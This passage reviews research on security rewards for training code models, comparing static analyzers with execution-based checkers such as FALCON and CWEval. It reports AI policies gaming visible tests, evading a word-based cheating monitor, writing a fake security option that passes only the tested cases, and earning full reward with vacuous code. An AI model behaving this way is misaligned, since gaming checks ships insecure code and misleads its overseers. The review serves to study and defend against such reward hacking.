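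Combining static analyzers helps less than combining reward models trained with different seeds. Much of the disagreement between such models is random, and combining them can filter it out. An analyzer's misses follow from its rules, so if no analyzer in the set has a rule for missing permission checks, no combination of them will flag a missing check.

### Combined rewards in training

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder policies on three security checkers (REAL's detector, SecCodePRM and FALCON), with one run for each checker alone and one for each pair. For the pairs, the reward was the average of the two scores, and the rest of the GRPO setup was unchanged. The table gives Func-Sec@1 on the 164 held-out tasks.

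| Source of the security reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Le and colleagues report scores for the two FALCON pairs but don't say which score belongs to which pair. The table assigns the scores in the order in which the paper lists the rewards, so the last two rows could be swapped at either size.

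Averaging REAL's detector with SecCodePRM did not improve on the detector alone, scoring about one task lower at 3B and less than one task lower at 7B. It beat SecCodePRM alone by about 14 tasks at 3B. Averaging may therefore be useful to a developer who doesn't know which of two checkers is worse.

There are three possible reasons. Averaging rewards a policy for fooling either checker. REAL's detector and SecCodePRM also both analyze source code without running it, so they may miss many of the same flaws. Finally, SecCodePRM's scores may have varied less within a group than the detector's pass-or-fail verdicts, in which case the detector would have dominated the average.

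Both pairs that included FALCON beat FALCON alone at both model sizes. One pair gained 13 or 14 tasks, and the other gained about four, a gain small enough to be chance. If the labels are right, SecCodePRM was the better partner at 7B even though it was the worst reward alone. A plausible explanation is that the source-code checkers can penalize flaws that FALCON's fixed attacks never trigger, while FALCON limits how much a policy gains by exploiting their errors. The runs that included FALCON also had lower KL divergence from the starting model.

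The experiment doesn't show whether these gains came from combining different kinds of checker or from FALCON's own strength. FALCON was the best of the three rewards when used alone, so any average that included it had a strong component. Averaging two sets of attacks, or two equally accurate checkers of different kinds, would help separate the two explanations.

Le and colleagues contrast the failure of the REAL and SecCodePRM pair with earlier evidence that conservative ensembles reduce overoptimization. But they tried only averaging, which Coste and colleagues had warned was not conservative, so their result doesn't show that taking the minimum, using a veto or penalizing disagreement would fail. A veto might stop a policy from earning the security reward by fooling only one checker. But it would also turn every false alarm from REAL's detector into a complete loss of that reward, and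 the detector is designed to accept extra false alarms.

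## Judging code by attacking it while it runs

Running a program exposes some flaws that a static analyzer misses. In the item search, the program fails a security test if the attack string still returns everybody's items, however the model phrased the query. Deleting the query would stop the attack, but then a functional test that searches for an existing item would fail. Running both tests can therefore catch flaws hidden from the analyzer and features the model deleted, but only in the behavior the tests cover. A failed attack is weak evidence of security by itself, because attacks also fail when the server is unreachable.

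### Security tests with known answers

Peng and colleagues built CWEval around tests of this kind, with 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five languages. To show why such tests are needed, they use a CodeQL rule that looks for careless checks of web addresses. A program that should redirect users only to a trusted site might accept any address containing the site's name, which an attacker can put in the path of a hostile address. The rule caught two insecure versions of such a check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. A test runs the code on a hostile address and compares the result with the correct one, so it doesn't matter how the check is written.

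On CWEval, which tests function and security on the same tasks, SafeCoder's fine-tuning cut CodeLlama-7B's share of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4% and its share of programs that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. On separate benchmarks for function and security, the fine-tuning had appeared to make the model safer without reducing its functionality. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

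Tests like these take skilled work, because each task also needs a secure and an insecure solution to check the tests against. Language models translated the tasks into other programming languages, and the researchers then reviewed each translation by hand. They attributed the small number of tasks to limited staff. In a comparable job, the maintainers of the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes each, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

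### How FALCON reaches a verdict

FALCON, the framework by Le and colleagues, uses a language model to propose attacks. Separate checks judge what happens when the attacks run, so the model never has to state the correct outcome, which is the hardest part of writing a security test.

The attacking model receives the task description, the code and one function to attack. In the repair experiments, it writes five to ten scripts. Each script calls the function with one hostile input and prints what it observed. The model must not state an expected result or a verdict. For the item search, a script could create items for two users, search as wiley with the attack string, and record the query that reached the database and the rows that came back. Scripts mark their hostile inputs and planted files with distinctive strings called canaries, so a canary in the output shows where the data went. They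 also intercept commands and network requests and record the arguments, so nothing dangerous runs.

Faithfulness checks come next, because a script can produce false evidence. It might define its own version of the function and attack that instead, or read a secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON has 12 rules against such scripts. Nine inspect the script before it runs, and three inspect the record of the run to confirm that the observed effect came from the function under attack. Across 24,515 scripts for a benchmark of repository-level tasks, the nine rejected 2.05% and the three rejected another 9.35%. The nine rules amount to a small static analyzer. Outside Python they match surface patterns, as such tools often do, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can miss a substitution in an unusual form.

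The crash oracle then checks for memory errors and other abnormal terminations. An ordinary error message doesn't count as a crash, since a program that rejects a hostile input is behaving correctly.

After that, 21 deterministic detectors, which cover 33 CWE entries, each search the record for signs of a specific exploit. Le and colleagues derived each detector from its CWE entry and tuned none of them on benchmark results. The SQL injection detector fires if the attack string appears inside the query text and no separate parameter carries it. The path traversal detector fires if the program reads or writes a file that the script planted outside the allowed folder. The detector for missing permission checks fires if the program gives a protected item to a user whom the task describes as unauthorized, so it depends on the task stating who may see what.

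If no detector fires, a simple rule clears records that contain nothing suspicious, and a language-model judge decides the rest. The judge reads the record and the task description but never the code. One violation in any valid script makes the whole program insecure.

### Accuracy on attacks that already exist

To measure these checks, Le and colleagues ran CWEval's own test inputs, whose correct verdicts are known, on code by three GPT models.

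| Checker | Insecure cases caught (%) | Secure cases wrongly flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash oracle alone | 68.34 | 2.16 | 83.05 |
| Crash oracle and detectors | 97.38 | 2.33 | 97.54 |
| All stages, with GPT-5.2 as the judge | 99.80 | 2.73 | 98.58 |
| GPT-5.2 reading every run record | 99.82 | 23.92 | 87.99 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 71.95 | 50.43 | 61.16 |
| CodeQL | 33.58 | 17.95 | 56.68 |

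The deterministic stages need no language model and outperform every checker that reads code. But the comparison favors them, because they only had to recognize an attack that someone had already found, while CodeQL and the source-code judge had to find the flaw themselves. Each label also applies to a single test, not to the whole program. If a program resists one attack and falls to another, a checker that flags the program scores one hit and one false alarm, which may make CodeQL and the source-code judge look worse than they are.

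GPT-5.2, working alone as the judge, found the question easier once an attack had run. Its accuracy rose from 61% on source code to 88% on run records, and judging the run records cost about half as much. The full FALCON verifier cost about a fourteenth as much as judging source code, because its deterministic stages settle most cases before the judge is needed.

The 2.33% false-alarm rate is for one run of one script, and a single reported violation fails the program. With eight scripts and independent errors, 17% of secure programs would fail. Errors probably cluster on the same programs, which would lower that figure. FALCON's repair loop also maintained or improved functionality, which would have been difficult with frequent false alarms.

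### When the analyzer and the exploit disagree

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attacker and defender models against each other. The attacker edits a real web application to complete a development task while hiding a weakness in the edit. The defender reviews the edit and classifies it as vulnerable or not. The defender never writes code, so the study is about detecting flaws rather than generating secure code.

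An attacker earns reward only if its edit applies, builds, passes the tests and completes the task, and a prepared exploit then succeeds against the running application. On some tasks it must instead make a harmless edit, and the exploit must fail. To choose places for weaknesses, Pahwa and colleagues weakened a spot in a copy of the application and kept that spot only if an existing exploit worked on the weakened copy and failed on the original, much as CWEval pairs its solutions. They also ran a static analyzer, but only to label the type of weakness, so neither side could earn reward by fooling it.

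This arrangement gave them 600 edits with both a static verdict and an executed one.

| | An exploit worked | No exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyzer flagged the edit | 390 | 35 |
| The analyzer passed the edit | 19 | 156 |

The analyzer wrongly flagged 18.3% of the edits that no exploit could attack and missed 4.6% of those that an exploit could. By contrast, in most of the evidence on model-written code, including the results on SecEvalPlus and CWEval, analyzers erred mainly by missing flaws.

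The way Pahwa and colleagues selected the flaws probably explains most of the difference. Many of the flaws occur at calls on a fixed list of dangerous operations. The analyzer uses the same list, so it already had rules for these flaws, but it would not have rules for many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus. The false alarms arise because an analyzer can detect that outside data might reach a dangerous call but often can't determine whether an attack would succeed. Pahwa and colleagues searched one application using the same list of operations and found 86 candidate places, but an exploit worked at only 38.

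Some of the 35 false alarms may be real flaws, because each exploit can confirm only one type of weakness. Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that their exploits don't cover flaws that take several steps to exploit or depend on the application's state.

The harm from each kind of error depends on what is rewarded. The attackers in *Peer Pressure* are rewarded for insecure code, so under a static verdict they could have been rewarded for the 35 edits that had no working exploit, 8.2% of those the analyzer flagged. A policy that learns to write secure code is rewarded for a clean verdict, so it benefits when the analyzer misses a vulnerability. Of the 175 edits that the analyzer passed, 19 (10.9%) had a working exploit.

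The trained defenders are not a good substitute for running the code. The best one averaged 87.0% accuracy over vulnerable and clean edits to the application it had trained on, but 64.8% on four applications it had never seen, where guessing would score 50%.

### Flaws that no attack triggers

A clean verdict from FALCON means only that none of the attacks tried exposed a violation. Le and colleagues measured how much the number of attacks matters by attacking code that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval. The table gives the share of the 119 tasks on which the full verifier found that at least one script exposed a violation.

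| Scripts requested per task | GPT-OSS-20B as attacker (%) | GPT-5.4 as attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.29 | 20.17 |
| 2–5 | 14.29 | 26.89 |
| 5–10 | 16.81 | 36.13 |
| 10–20 | 16.81 | 40.34 |

GPT-5.4 exposed half as many programs with one script as with 10 to 20, and the number was still rising at the largest script count. The weaker model found little more with 20 scripts than with one. Some of GPT-5.4's rise may be false alarms, because each extra script could raise one. No one labeled all the insecure programs, so the table can't show how many flaws none of the scripts found.

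As the attacking model, GPT-5.4 exposed 26.05% of programs when given the correct weakness type (CWE) as a hint, about the same as without a hint, but only 16.81% when given a wrong one. A developer who focuses the attacks on a guessed weakness therefore risks missing the real one.

Coverage gets harder as programs grow. Le and colleagues also tested FALCON with coding agents that edit whole projects, using SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks whose reference solutions change 172 lines on average, compared with 10 on CWEval. FALCON attacked each patch and returned any violation to the agent for up to five rounds, with no training. The share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criteria rose by 3 to 5 points for each of four models, to between 17% and 25%. On CWEval, the same kind of feedback had added about 25 points to Func-Sec@1. Missing attacks may explain only part of this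 difference, because the agents may also have failed to repair flaws that the scripts did expose.

### Full security credit without evidence

FALCON works differently in training than in the repair loop. The training reward leaves out the language-model judge and resolves every unclear case in the code's favor.

| What happens when the scripts run | Verdict in the repair loop | r_sec in training |
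|---|---|---|
| A script triggers the crash oracle or a detector | Insecure | 0 |
| Only the language-model judge finds a violation | Insecure | 1 |
| Valid scripts run and expose no violation | Secure | 1 |
| No script yields valid evidence | No evidence | 1 |

Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalizing correct code, but it also rewards code that passes vacuously. An empty file contains no function to attack, so the scripts produce no evidence and the file gets the full security reward. A policy trained with FALCON therefore depends on its unit tests as much as one trained with an analyzer does. FALCON's policies still did better on held-out tests than those trained on the other rewards, so this gap evidently didn't ruin the training.

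Reusing the same scripts throughout training creates another weakness. Qwen3-8B wrote them in advance, after reading the untrained policy's solutions. If each script has a 20% chance of triggering a particular flaw, eight scripts would all miss it 17% of the time. A flaw that fixed scripts miss earns the full reward every time the policy writes it, in all 50 passes through the data. If a model wrote new scripts for each pass, they would miss the same flaw in only about one pass in six.

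The policy can also start writing code that the scripts weren't written to handle. A script that intercepts Python's `subprocess.run` may record nothing if the policy runs commands through `os.popen` instead. The policy may also learn a filter that blocks the text `'a'='a'` but lets `'b'='b'` through, though it would have to find such a filter by trial and error because the scripts are hidden from it. Le and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

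Pahwa and colleagues have evidence that a model learns less from a fixed opponent. Their defender reached 60.8% when trained against a frozen attacker and 64.8% when the attacker kept adapting, while fine-tuning without an attacker reached 59.3%. Their defender reviews code, but the result supports rewriting the attacks as the policy changes.

### Test suites that accept wrong code

Running code is only as reliable a check as the tests used to judge the result. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined this for general programming tasks. Its first version, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified accepted a wrong patch. The audit later lowered the figure to 22.4%, because the supposed exploits on three of those tasks turned out to be the correct fix. The rate rose to 57.8% with a stronger model as the attacker, so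 the measured rate of loopholes depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

Some of the accepted patches would create security problems. A model asked to cheat on SWE-bench Pro V2 wrote a security option, `--untrusted-args`, that rejected only the two arguments that appeared in the tests. The audit also examined model-written patches that developers had kept because they passed the tests and then used to fine-tune another model. The audit ran 873 of these patches and compared them with the correct fixes, and language-model reviewers judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of the 60 removed the encryption and signature checks from code that issues access tokens. Selecting patches by tests had therefore rewarded insecure code, even though no reinforcement learning took place.

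Having a model write more tests often fails to fix a weak checker. The audit had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits and ran each test on the correct solution first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. The failing tests that the audit examined closely had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the documented behavior. A reward that used such tests would penalize correct code.

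A test that accepts the correct solution may not block the exploit. The audit ran tests that had passed this check and been approved by a language-model judge. It could settle 42 cases this way, and in 16 of them the test also accepted the exploit. A new test therefore needs to run on both a correct solution and a known wrong one, as CWEval's tests do. These results come from 11 tasks, and a stronger model might write better tests, but they support FALCON's decision to have its attacking model propose inputs without stating the right answer.

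Policies learn to exploit visible tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming contest problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. The paper used 12 hidden tests per problem to check whether the solutions actually worked. It compared ordinary training with runs in which a monitor of the model's internal states subtracted a penalty from the reward for apparent cheating.

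| Result on held-out problems | Visible tests only (%) | With a strong penalty for cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing solutions that cheated | 82–91 | 1–5 |
| Attempts that passed the visible tests honestly | 5–8 | 27–32 |
| Attempts that passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests | 3–6 | 16–17 |

Without the penalty, most of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. With the penalty, close to half of the honest solutions that passed the visible tests still failed the hidden ones, so the visible tests were also too weak to show that an honest solution worked.

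The rates may overstate how readily a policy cheats without encouragement. Jiang and colleagues collected the data for their monitors with prompts that told the model to pass by any means. With a neutral prompt, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts. The penalty also had to be large to reduce cheating. The reward was 1 for passing minus λ times the monitor's score, so with λ = 0.5, a cheat that the monitor recognized with certainty still received 0.5, more than an honest failure. At that setting, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, the same as with no penalty.

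One penalty in these experiments came from a simple detector that looked only at which words the code contained. Reinforcement learning taught the policy to evade this detector while still taking the shortcuts it was meant to catch. By step 240, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, which now mostly lacked comments, and cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions. Within the same number of steps, the policy didn't evade a detector that combined 22 features of the code and tests. Neither detector looks for security flaws, but the first result makes it more plausible that a policy would learn to rewrite vulnerable code until an analyzer passed it.

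### What a careful training setup would combine

The code would first have to pass strict functional tests that the policy can't see. These tests need to exercise the features most likely to trigger an alert or be attacked and, if the program is a server, connect to it from outside.

The security reward would combine fixed tests with attack scripts. The tests, each of which passes a secure solution and fails an insecure one, would cover the known weakness in each task. The scripts would have no expected outcomes and would be used to find other weaknesses. A model other than the policy should rewrite them every few passes to attack the policy's current code. Pahwa and colleagues point out that a policy that wrote its own exploit check could earn reward with a check that always succeeds.

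The gate already denies the reward to programs that fail their functional tests, even if no script reaches them. If no script reaches a program that passes, the problem is probably in the scripts, and the trainer could drop the security term for that task instead of giving full credit or none. Adding a source-code checker would give some protection against flaws that no script triggers, since pairing FALCON with one improved on FALCON alone.

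Running the scripts is practical for small programs. Le and colleagues' training runs scored 262,000 programs each, so five to ten scripts per program means 1.3 to 2.6 million executions. At one second each, that is about 360 to 730 hours on a single processor, and the work is easy to split across many. Testing whole applications is slower. Pahwa and colleagues had to build and test an application for every edit, and they report that this step, rather than the graphics processors, limited the speed of training. They limited each run to 2,000 edits.

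The human time needed is a bigger obstacle. At 50 minutes per task, writing checked tests would take about 550 hours for the 655 training tasks that Le and colleagues used, and about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work, for SecCoderX's 24,000 training prompts. Models can draft the tests, but many drafts would need rejecting, as the audit's 61.9% figure shows. The audit spent only $45.88 on model calls to run its own probes on the 873 patches.

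A team without enough compute to attack every program could keep a lightweight analyzer as the reward and attack only a sample. Sampling 5% of a 512-program batch gives about 26 programs, or 260 over ten batches. That is enough to notice if the share of analyzer-approved programs that can be successfully attacked doubles from 10% to 20%. The team could use these results to decide when to stop training, but sampling wouldn't keep the policy from learning to exploit the analyzer.
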